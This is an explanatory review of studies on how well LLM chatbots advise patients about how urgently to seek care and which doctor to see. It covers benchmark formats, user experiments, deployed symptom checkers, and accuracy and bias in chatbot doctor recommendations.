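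Accuracy across all 17 scenarios was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% without them. In the asthma case, accuracy rose from 74% with the instructions to 90% without them. All of that gain came from the longer of two patient messages, where correct replies rose from 12 to 20 out of 25. For the other message, which was very short, the models recommended emergency care every time, with or without the instructions.

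Their clearest evidence comes from giving each model the same asthma case 50 times. The model chose from lettered answers 25 times and replied in its own words the other 25. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Lettered answers | Free reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
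| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the five models, the format alone caused sound advice to be recorded as a failure. It is less clear that this happened to ChatGPT Health. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original prompts for the two emergencies, including the lettered answers, the pattern reversed. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of each case, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in seven of 16 for asthma and nine of 16 for ketoacidosis. Removing instructions from the original prompts helped some models and hurt others. So the paper's statement that every model got ketoacidosis right in every trial applies only to its own version of the case.

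The ban on clarifying questions has even less support as a cause. When the team added or removed one restriction at a time in the asthma case, only the restriction to lettered answers had a large effect. None of the tests let a model ask a question and get an answer, so they can't show how much a real exchange would have helped.

The team acknowledges other limits. They could not get access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested the kinds of models behind it rather than the product itself. One of the researchers directed LLMs to write the scenarios and checked them. The two LLMs that judged the free replies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models tested. Even without the exam-style instructions, three in ten replies recommended the wrong level of urgency.

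Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered a similar criticism during peer review. They defended the fixed choices as a way to compare responses without having to interpret free text. They conceded that the format might suppress hedged advice and that they had not tried other wordings. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower limit, because real patients give less complete information than a vignette does. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply with a position that is safer on the evidence from these two studies: the rate in actual use could be higher or lower, because real patients also misdescribe their symptoms and can answer follow-up questions.

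### Advice that comes too early

Letting a chatbot ask questions helps only if it actually asks them. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested this by scoring a model's advice to the patient at each stage of a conversation, instead of giving the model the whole case at once.

In one example, a user writes only that she feels dizzy and asks what to do. The best response is to ask for more information and include a brief safety precaution, because she needs emergency care if one side of her body is weak but may need only food and rest if she skipped lunch and already feels better. ChatGPT-5.5 told her to sit or lie down, gave a long list of symptoms that warrant calling 9-1-1, went through the common causes and put its questions at the end. Each part was reasonable, but a dizzy person would have had trouble figuring out what to do first.

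The researchers built 500 cases from existing collections of medical conversations and patient questions. Each case has one to three stages, and at each stage the model sees everything the patient has disclosed so far. The correct action is one of four: ask for more information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent professional care, or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.5 classified each reply by the action it communicated. The main results are for 11 models on 269 stages that the researchers had held back for the final test.

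Given only the patient's words, the models chose the correct action between 33% and 52% of the time. Adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to between 46% and 64%. The study's main measure, macro-F1, gives each of the four actions equal weight. For each action, it combines the share of cases needing that action in which the model chose it with the share of the model's choices of that action that were correct. The best model's macro-F1 was 50.4 out of 100 without the instruction and 63.4 with it.

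The models did worst at stages where they should have asked for more information. They asked in only 19.0% of those stages without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often they recommended a non-urgent visit instead, and the instruction increased that mistake from 282 to 338 of 814 replies. Advice given too early can end the conversation before the patient mentions an important detail, or send someone to a doctor when one more question would have shown that they could stay home.

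Models score higher when they have all the patient's information. In the publicly released half of the test cases, average accuracy without the instruction was 46.5% across all stages but 59.2% at the last stage, when the patient had disclosed everything. The models got every stage right in 22.0% of cases. A test that presents a complete vignette, as the ChatGPT Health study did, doesn't measure how well a model decides, before the patient has disclosed everything, whether it has enough information to give advice.

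This also makes it less likely that ordinary conversation would fix the errors in exam-style tests. Hua and colleagues left the models free to ask questions, but the models mostly gave advice instead. An OpenAI spokesperson provided data showing that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as an earlier version, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). But a sixfold increase from a very low rate could still leave many questions unasked.

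The measured rate of asking questions may be somewhat too low because the researchers capped replies at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. They estimate that the cap may have affected 14.3% of replies given without the instruction. It could cut off questions that come at the end of a reply, where ChatGPT-5.5 put them for the dizzy user. Classifying a mixed reply as a single action also requires judgment. In a check of 120 replies, one human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5's classification 95% of the time and another 85%.

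The reference answers also warrant caution because GPT-5.5 helped construct the cases, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee, rather than a panel of experienced clinicians, reviewed the doubtful ones. Rebuilt conversations are also cleaner than real ones because the patients reliably supply the missing facts at the next stage.

### Missed emergencies and needless visits among 1,000 users

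An error rate means little until it is applied to a realistic mix of users. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and 20 of them have an emergency. Hua and colleagues report how often each model failed to recommend urgent care when it was needed and how often it recommended urgent care when it was not. Their "urgent" category includes same-day care as well as emergencies, so these rates are only a stand-in for error rates on emergencies.

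Without any added instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 15.7% of urgent cases and raised a false alarm in 18.3% of the others. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 users had an emergency, it would miss about three of them (0.157 × 20) and needlessly send about 179 of the other 980 to urgent care (0.183 × 980). It would tell about 196 people in all to get urgent care, and about one in 12 of them would have an emergency. If only two of the 1,000 users had an emergency, that share would fall to about one in 110, even with the same error rates.

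Other models make the trade differently:

| Model | Urgent cases missed | False alarms | Missed emergencies among 20 | Needless urgent visits among 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% | 3 | 179 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% | 4 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3% | 5.5% | 7 | 54 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 20.2% | 1 | 198 |
| Gemini Flash Lite with the short instruction | 19.6% | 6.4% | 4 | 63 |

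These figures apply only if everyone follows the advice. They are also imprecise. The test included only 51 urgent stages, so one more miss changes a model's rate by about two percentage points. Developers have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

The ChatGPT Health results give a much wider range. At the headline rate of 51.6%, ChatGPT Health would fail to recognize about ten of the 20 emergencies. It would miss 17 or 18 if all 20 users had an asthma attack like the one in the study, and perhaps none if they all had textbook emergencies. If half of the remaining 980 users could safely stay home, it would still advise about 318 of those 490 to see a doctor, or about 467 if it had only their symptoms and history. Most of these would not necessarily be emergency visits, since the advice might be to see a doctor within a few weeks.

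A missed emergency is far worse than a needless visit, but needless visits crowd the departments that treat real emergencies. The last two rows of the table show how easily a developer can unintentionally shift the balance between these errors. The short instruction to be safe caused Gemini Flash Lite to miss more emergencies, while preventing about 49 needless urgent visits for each additional emergency missed.

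## What changes when a real person is asking

A chatbot that scores well on prepared cases may still not help the people who use it. How often users make the right decision depends on what they tell the chatbot and how they interpret its answer, as well as on the chatbot's own accuracy.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose eight in ten users give a chatbot the facts it needs, the chatbot answers nine in ten of those users correctly, and seven in ten people who get a correct answer act on it. Only about half of all users (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7) then reach the right decision through the chatbot, although it is 90% accurate when it has the facts. Other users will choose correctly without its help or reject its bad advice, so people can also do better than the tool. Researchers therefore can't calculate users' accuracy from the tool's and have to measure it by watching people use the tool.

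### An experiment with 1,298 people

The best-known measurement is the UK experiment mentioned earlier. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions including a common cold, gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included details irrelevant to the decision. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five dispositions for each: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider. A condition counted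 as relevant if at least one of them listed it.

The participants were adults in the UK who were asked to imagine being at home with the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

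Participants chose a disposition and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. A list counted as correct if at least one condition on it was relevant. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked it the same questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
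| User's final answer included one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right disposition | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People who used the models did worse on both measures. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports that 47% of the control group named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the LLM users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and they were more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

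The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of disposition. Overall, participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

Most reports repeat the drop from 95% to under 35%, but it probably exaggerates the harm. A model can score by listing many conditions, whereas participants listed only 1.33 on average. The gap in dispositions, which matter more to a patient deciding where to go, was much smaller, at about 12 percentage points or a little more. This was partly because the models on their own chose the wrong disposition in more than four cases out of ten.

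The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, as saying that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous." The experiment more strongly supports the milder conclusion that these chatbots did not help people choose care better than their usual sources did. It found no significant evidence that chatbots made those choices worse.

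Participants may not have noticed the lack of benefit. Those who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer was lost

The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 scenarios. In conversation with users, they mentioned one in about 69, and users included one in their final answer in fewer than 35. The first drop comes from the exchange of information, and the second, larger drop comes from what users did with the reply. Roughly half or more of the users who were shown a relevant condition left it out of their answer.

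**Users left out symptoms.** Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Thirty conversations are too few for a precise rate, but the omissions are striking because these participants, unlike the woman with the tight chest, had the symptoms in writing in front of them.

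**The model misread the message or strayed from it.** In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on one term, such as "Saudi Arabia," that was not central to the case. In two others, it began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In one conversation, a model recommended that a participant in the UK call part of a US phone number and also the Australian emergency number.

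In the most alarming example, two people given the subarachnoid hemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. That justified some difference in the advice, but not a recommendation to rest, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. A doctor who heard the first person's description would have asked how the headache began.

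**Users often failed to pick out the right suggestion.** The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if users had picked at random from the conditions the chatbot mentioned.

People also judged the replies in their own ways. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident." Another withheld a fact and used it later to check the model's suggestions. Some recovered from a bad start, including a Llama 3 user whose scenario described pain from a kidney stone. After the model misinterpreted the symptoms, this user steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

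In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the last step alone by removing the conversation. They randomly assigned 600 adults in Germany to see advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker. Each participant read one of 27 case descriptions, based on what real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care, saw a screen with the tool's advice, and chose again. The researchers had already entered the case into the tool, so no participant could leave out a symptom.

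Ada's advice raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share was 54.8% before the advice and 54.2% after. So complete information was not enough to make ChatGPT's advice useful, at least with the version available in March 2024. Ada itself was correct in 19 of the 27 cases (about 70%), so its users came fairly close to its accuracy.

The researchers also interviewed 24 people who had used one of the tools. Some found the amount of information overwhelming, and some criticized generic replies. When a recommendation contradicted what participants thought, they tended to choose a doctor's visit or a higher level of urgency. This may explain why a correct answer can leave a decision unchanged or make it worse.

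### How much the objections weaken the result

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Better medical knowledge could improve the choice of disposition, where the models alone were far from perfect, but it could add little to the list of conditions, because the old models already named a relevant one in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario. To improve that list, a newer model would have to get more information from users or present its conclusions more clearly.

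A much larger trial in China may show whether newer models have done so. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a completed trial with 6,360 adults, who each read one of 48 vignettes. They gave up to three possible causes and a level of care, looked for information with either DeepSeek (versions v3 and r1) or a search engine, and answered again. The registry entry gives no results. The researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. The stricter limit may have removed more careless participants from the DeepSeek group and so biased the comparison in its favor.

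Another objection is that Bean's participants acted out illnesses they did not have. They were paid £2.25 and had nothing to lose by a wrong answer, so they may have put in less effort than a worried patient would. A real patient also knows things about her body that no scenario contains. But she may be frightened or in pain, and nobody has written out her symptoms for her. Role-playing could make chatbots look worse or better than they are in real use.

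Because the control group could use any source they chose, the experiment can't show that chatbots are useless to someone who has no other source. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found that laypeople without help chose the right level of care in 47.3% to 62.4% of cases, so there isn't always much for a tool to add. The comparison is fair for practical purposes, since most people who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine. It would be harder to repeat today because a control group searching the web would read a good deal of text written by an LLM, whereas AI summaries were still uncommon in search results in 2024.

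### Chatbots that ask first

If users don't know which facts matter, a chatbot could ask for them. Two Google studies tested this with people who brought their own health questions, which also avoids the problem of role-playing.

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, developed a "Wayfinding AI" that asks about the user's situation. In a first round of interviews, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. In the second round, a revised version put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider."

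The researchers then put the questions in the main column of the screen and the answer so far in a second column. In the final study, 130 people tried this version of the Wayfinding AI and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was based on, in random order. In the conversations that participants shared, the Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for Gemini. Conversations about symptoms averaged about five turns with the Wayfinding AI and just over three with Gemini.

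Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation than the comparison AI, but had no clear preference about which to use in the future. The study measured satisfaction, not whether anyone reached a better decision. It also changed the screen layout and the model's behavior together, so either could have caused the difference.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) did measure accuracy. Through the Fitbit app, the study recruited people in the United States who had symptoms and randomly assigned each to one of five styles of conversation, all based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one, the user led, much as with an ordinary chatbot. In the other four, the model interviewed the user. Two of these covered the standard questions doctors ask, such as when the symptom started, where it is and what makes it worse. The other two let the model decide what to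 ask. Everyone received a list of possible conditions.

Of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a clinician, which served as the reference answer. The model was counted as accurate if this diagnosis was among its top five. The four interview styles were on average 27.6% more accurate than the style in which the user led, and each was individually more accurate than that style. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that has to ask questions before it answers may therefore not need a doctor's script.

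The team also had clinicians write their own lists of diagnoses from 517 of the conversations. The odds that the list contained the reported diagnosis were 2.56 times as high for the model as for the clinicians. Both worked from interviews the model had conducted, and the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, so the result can't show that the model would outperform a doctor who conducts the interview.

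The improvement from asking first is the best evidence that developers can reduce the first loss, the one caused by missing facts. The reference diagnoses were self-reported, and only 9% of participants reported one, but these weaknesses affected all five styles and are unlikely to explain the difference between them. The study by Breda and colleagues does not address the second loss. Even when a list of five contains the right condition, the user still has to choose it, and Bean's participants chose badly among two or three. The Breda study also had no group without AI and did not measure whether people sought the right care.

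Newer models also seem to be better at gathering information, although the evidence comes from tests without patients. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request clinical information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 68.1%, and newer models generally scored higher. All 32 were weakest at weighing possible diagnoses against each other, which is also where Bean's participants needed help.

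Telling a model to ask questions may not work. Sayres and colleagues cite research in which this instruction made LLMs perform worse. A more controlled design has the software follow a fixed protocol. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that picks one of 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association and leads the user through it in ordinary language. The system put the right flowchart among its top three in 95.3% of 2,000 simulated conversations and interpreted users' replies correctly in 99.1% of tests.

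Those figures may not hold when real people are asking. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with an LLM playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated patients' performance on a given scenario also only weakly predicted how well people would do on it.

None of these studies uses a current chatbot to repeat Bean's comparison, so it is unclear whether the gap between how well a chatbot does alone and how well people do when using it has narrowed. Chatbots that ask questions before answering should narrow it somewhat, but Breda and colleagues point out that the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation.

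### Patients in a Portuguese hospital network

The ESSENCE study, reported in *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026), followed real patients beyond the advice to the care they received. The researchers built Ada's symptom checker into the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, and enrolled 1,470 adults between November 2023 and October 2024. Most of the researchers worked for Ada Health or CUF, which both stood to gain from a good result. An Ada employee did the statistical analysis and a team at CUF audited it. The German research ministry paid for the study.

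Patients stated what care they planned to seek, answered Ada's questions, read a report with likely conditions and advice, and stated their plan again. Only then did the app show them buttons for booking care, such as a video consultation. The researchers followed patients through CUF's records for 14 days and emailed those who had not appeared there. They learned what 721 people did, and 717 of these had also stated a plan at the start:

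| Level of care | Planned before using Ada | Actually used |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

Many patients went to primary care instead of a specialist. The paper's table shows that more patients went to the emergency department than had planned to, although its discussion mentions reduced emergency visits. Of the 96 who had planned an emergency visit, 37 went elsewhere or stayed home, while 93 others went without having planned to.

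The increase may have been a good thing. CUF physicians reviewed 132 of the emergency visits and judged 95 appropriate. Of those 95 patients, 54 had not intended to go. The physicians could also assess 29 of the patients who gave up a planned emergency visit, and decided that 27 had not needed one. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had told both to seek emergency care, but one saw a primary care doctor and the other saw a specialist.

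A panel of three CUF physicians judged which level of care would have been best for patients who did not go to the emergency department. Before using Ada, 29.8% of 382 patients had an appropriate plan, and 64.4% ended up with appropriate care. This is the study's most impressive result, but little of the improvement had appeared when patients finished reading Ada's report. Among the 363 who stated a plan before and after using Ada, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% to 35.3%.

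Most of the change therefore came after patients had seen the booking buttons. A convenient appointment with a primary care doctor may have influenced them more than the advice did. Cotte and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two effects, because they have no record of which buttons patients used. They argue that the report still mattered, since patients with an appropriate plan after reading it were more likely to get appropriate care. But those patients may simply have had better judgment or a more obvious problem.

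Without a control group, the study also can't show how many patients would have changed their plans anyway. Symptoms can get worse or clear up within two weeks, and a specialist may have no free appointment. The sample was also selective, because the 721 patients whose behavior is known are less than 5% of the more than 16,000 people who completed the assessment. To enroll, patients had to share their report with CUF, and sharing it appeals mainly to people who intend to see a doctor there.

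That selection may explain a difference from the German trial, as Cotte and colleagues note. Ada's advice in that trial raised the share of people who recognized that a case was suitable for self-care from 13.1% to 36.9%, but in Portugal the share of patients who looked after themselves hardly changed.

The tool was more accurate than the patients here too, though by less than in Bean's experiment. Ada gave the most appropriate advice about urgency in 77.0% of cases outside the emergency department, and 64.4% of patients got appropriate care.

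### Language and health literacy

People who read with difficulty or speak the local language poorly might gain the most from a patient tool or be the least able to use one. The trials provide little evidence about them. Bean and colleagues accepted only English speakers, and Kopka and colleagues accepted only people proficient in German. More than half of the participants in the German trial had a university degree, as did 61% in the final Wayfinding study. All participants in these studies had signed up for online research, which requires some ease with written instructions.

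The best chatbot can depend on the language of the question. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices* cites a test in which several models answered dental questions in English and Chinese. GPT-4o scored highest in English, with 74.0% to DeepSeek-R1's 60.0%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored highest in Chinese, with 76.1%. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot will answer a patient in another language, and the way patients phrase their questions adds further uncertainty.

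Models also differ in how hard their answers are to read. The review *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (2026) describes one comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 explained knee ligament surgery more clearly than ChatGPT, which covered more but required a higher reading level. Only one of the review's 105 articles on patient education and communication was a randomized trial. Most of the others evaluated the text itself, and a reading-level formula doesn't measure whether a patient understood that she should go to the hospital tonight.

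Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues that the public needs to be taught how to ask AI for health advice, although he concedes that the NHS has no obvious mandate to teach this. The AAFP article on consumer health tools instead says that chatbots must get much better at eliciting facts that patients don't know are relevant.

The evidence so far favors the AAFP's position. Breda and colleagues improved accuracy by changing only the software, and participants in the Wayfinding interviews readily answered questions when they could see them. Teaching could still help people judge the reply, but none of these trials tested that. Teaching would also tend to reach people who already read well and look for advice, unless someone designed it for those who don't.

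## Help in choosing a doctor or hospital

Once a patient knows what kind of care she needs, she has to find someone to provide it. Few health conversations with chatbots are about choosing a doctor or hospital, but a bad answer can leave her waiting for weeks or with a bill her insurer won't pay. A good recommendation is also harder to define than good advice about how soon to seek care, because two patients with the same bad knee may sensibly choose different surgeons.

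### What a recommendation has to get right

No single source covers everything a patient needs to know:

| What she needs | Usual source | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| The right specialty | Hospital and practice websites | Good on training, weaker on what the doctor treats now |
| Quality for her condition | Official ratings | Based on collected data, but often for a whole hospital |
| Insurance coverage | The insurer's directory | Often wrong or out of date |
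| Distance | A directory and a map | Good if the doctor really works at that address |
| Availability | A live booking system or a phone call | Good, but a booking system lists only its members |
| Language | A directory or practice website | Usually reported by the practice itself |
| Her own priorities | The patient | Available only if the tool asks |

Insurers' directories of doctors often contain errors. When the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services checked the directories of private Medicare plans in 2018, just under 49% of the listed locations had at least one error, such as a wrong phone number or a doctor who did not work there. In 2023, Butala and colleagues reported that 81% of the physicians they could compare across five large insurers' directories had inconsistent addresses or specialties. Some of these inconsistencies are harmless, since a doctor may work at two addresses,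 but a tool that relies on one directory will repeat its errors.

Official ratings are more carefully compiled but often too broad. Medicare's website gives each hospital up to five stars for performance across many conditions, so a five-star hospital may have an ordinary record in knee surgery. The site also publishes hospitals' complication rates after hip and knee replacement, but not individual surgeons' rates, and it rates most hospitals as no different from the national average.

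Patient reviews can help someone judge whether a doctor listens and runs on time, but they are weak evidence of clinical skill. Daskivich and colleagues (2018) compared the online ratings of 78 specialists at a Los Angeles hospital with measures of their clinical performance and found that the ratings did not predict it. Hospitals write their own websites, partly to attract patients. Referrals aren't neutral either, because the referring doctor typically has a preferred surgeon or group, according to *Choosing the Right Surgeon for You*, a guide from the American Association of Hip and Knee Surgeons.

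### From a complaint to a shortlist

A patient might tell the tool that her knee hurts on the stairs and ask which doctor to see. The tool then has to work out which specialty she needs, find doctors in that specialty and rank them.

*CLARITY* (2025) describes a system that chooses a specialty in stages. An LLM proposes several possible diagnoses, picks a type of specialist for each and writes a short explanation. Mistakes at this stage affect everything that follows. In *Fine-Tuned Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers Versus ChatGPT*, ChatGPT recommended a specialty for 29,534 of 31,482 Korean patients' questions, but it gave 1,685 different answers, only half of which matched any of 27 hospital departments. The rest included medical schools and clinics that did not exist. Far fewer than half of the patients may have been affected, because each unmatched answer may have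 appeared only once or twice.

A chatbot may find doctors through its training text, a web search or a directory. Names from training text are the most likely to be outdated or invented. Fortune (2026) reports that Copilot Health uses provider directories and lets patients narrow the search by language and insurance. Microsoft says the data comes from H1 Ribbon and asks users to report wrong insurance or location details, but it gives no error rate.

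The last step is ranking. *A Zero-shot Explainable Doctor Ranking Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) uses an LLM to assess how well the text of each doctor's profile matches a need such as surgery for lung cancer. This helps find doctors whose profiles describe the right work, but it doesn't measure how well those doctors do that work.

Microsoft says that Copilot's provider search is not a recommender system, does not personalize results and presents all options impartially. In an earlier description, Microsoft (2025) said users could filter by ratings and Copilot would generate "personalized matches." The product may have changed since. Even without personalization, the order of the list can affect whom patients choose.

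Some tools can now book the appointment too. Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company, supplies live booking to Gemini, Amazon Health AI, Yelp and search engines (Pennic (2026), *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable*). *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that AI agents can book directly if they register and get the patient's consent, and that agent traffic on the platform had grown nearly 30-fold since July. In December Zocdoc added Meta's Muse, where patients can check their insurance deductible before booking with one of more than 200,000 providers (Pennic (2026), *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse*). Live booking is a much better guide to availability than a directory, but only for doctors who use Zocdoc.

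### Tests that asked for names

The earliest tests, from April 2023, went badly. Oca, Meller and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, asked three chatbots to name four good ophthalmologists in each of the 20 largest US cities. Each chatbot gave 80 names, of which 74% were wrong for ChatGPT, 68% for Bing Chat and 98% for Google Bard. A name counted as wrong if the person was not an ophthalmologist or did not practice within a two-and-a-half-hour drive of the city, and some of the people named were dead or had never existed.

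*Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons* (Parikh, Oca and colleagues, 2024) tested the same three chatbots later that month on a narrower specialty, surgery of the eyelids and the area around the eye. The researchers excluded 133 of 672 suggestions, mostly because the surgeon worked in another city or didn't exist. When they asked for the specialty by name, about 73% of the remaining individual doctors were specialists in it, but only 47% were when they asked for "a doctor who does eyelid lifts," the kind of wording patients are more likely to use.

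Those chatbots are long out of date, and newer ones do better, though unevenly. Gazan, Emrich and colleagues (2026) described back pain, a shoulder injury and a numb hand in a patient's words and asked three chatbots which doctor to see in two US towns (*Can Artificial Intelligence Direct Patients Towards a Complaint-Specific Provider?*). In a similar test, the same chatbots were asked for a knee replacement surgeon in those towns, Chicago and New York. The table shows how many of the names were appropriate, meaning that the doctor existed, practiced locally and treated the problem.

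| Request | ChatGPT | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor for a back, shoulder or hand complaint | 17 of 17 | 9 of 21 | 4 of 10 |
| A knee replacement surgeon | 14 of 19 | 26 of 30 | 9 of 25 |

ChatGPT did best at suggesting doctors for complaints and Gemini at suggesting knee surgeons, so neither result supports a general ranking of the chatbots. Most of the wrong suggestions for complaints were real local doctors in an irrelevant specialty, and a patient is less likely to notice that error than an invented name. In the knee surgeon test, all 24 surgeons suggested for New York were appropriate, compared with 25 of 50 elsewhere. Only 17 of the 74 phone numbers given for them were correct.

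A chatbot may also not name anyone. In *Comparative Performance of Current Patient-Accessible Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models*, ChatGPT suggested ways to look for a cosmetic surgeon. Bard named local surgeons, but it was unclear how it selected them.

These tests are small, and "appropriate" is a weak standard. A surgeon could meet it despite having a poor record, a full schedule and no contract with the patient's insurer. None of the tests included requests for a hospital, and none compared the chatbots with a search engine or a family doctor's referral.

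### Ratings, names and list order

Real doctors differ in many ways at once, so a chatbot's list of real names can't show why it chose them. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) therefore used invented doctors. Each time, a model saw profiles of five family doctors and had to recommend one. The researchers randomly varied the order of the profiles and their details, including rating, number of reviews, fee, years in practice, and names that suggested the doctor's sex and ethnicity. Seven models gave 40,068 usable responses. A model choosing at random would pick each doctor 20% of the time.

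Ratings had the largest effect. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 made the models 31.4 percentage points more likely to pick a doctor, and a fee of $190 instead of $90 made them 20.0 points less likely. Having 400 reviews instead of 12 added 8.4 points, while 28 years in practice instead of eight added only 2.1. The profiles contained no complication rates or other clinical results. A tool that searches review sites may also lack this information, in which case it would present the doctor patients like most as the best doctor.

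Affiliation with a university hospital made no clear difference. In the 2023 ophthalmology test, however, at least half of the ophthalmologists each chatbot named worked in academic medicine, compared with 17% of ophthalmologists nationally. This may be because academic doctors appear more often in chatbots' training text, which would help them when a chatbot has to recall names but not when it is given a list.

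The models picked doctors with female names 2.5 points more often than those with male names (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.2). They picked Hispanic, South Asian and Black names between 1.3 and 2.9 points more often than white names. But the results also differed among names meant to signal the same sex and ethnicity, so the models may partly have been responding to particular names, and the size of the group effects is uncertain. Six of the seven models were small ones that anyone can download, and the other was GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. In an exploratory run with 50 choices per model, four newer Claude models also favored women, and they picked East Asian names far more often than white ones, a pattern the main test had not found.

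Other tests show no consistent direction of bias. Only 8% of the ophthalmologists Bard named were women, compared with 27% of the profession. Weeks later, 33% of the eyelid surgeons it named were women, compared with 26% of their professional society. ChatGPT went from about the expected share of women to well below it. *Evaluation of Bias Towards Medical Professionals in Large Language Models* (2024) had models select candidates for medical specialties rather than doctors for patients, and found that GPT-4 and Mistral-Large favored some groups while Claude 3 did not. Developers therefore can't assume that a correction for one model will suit another.

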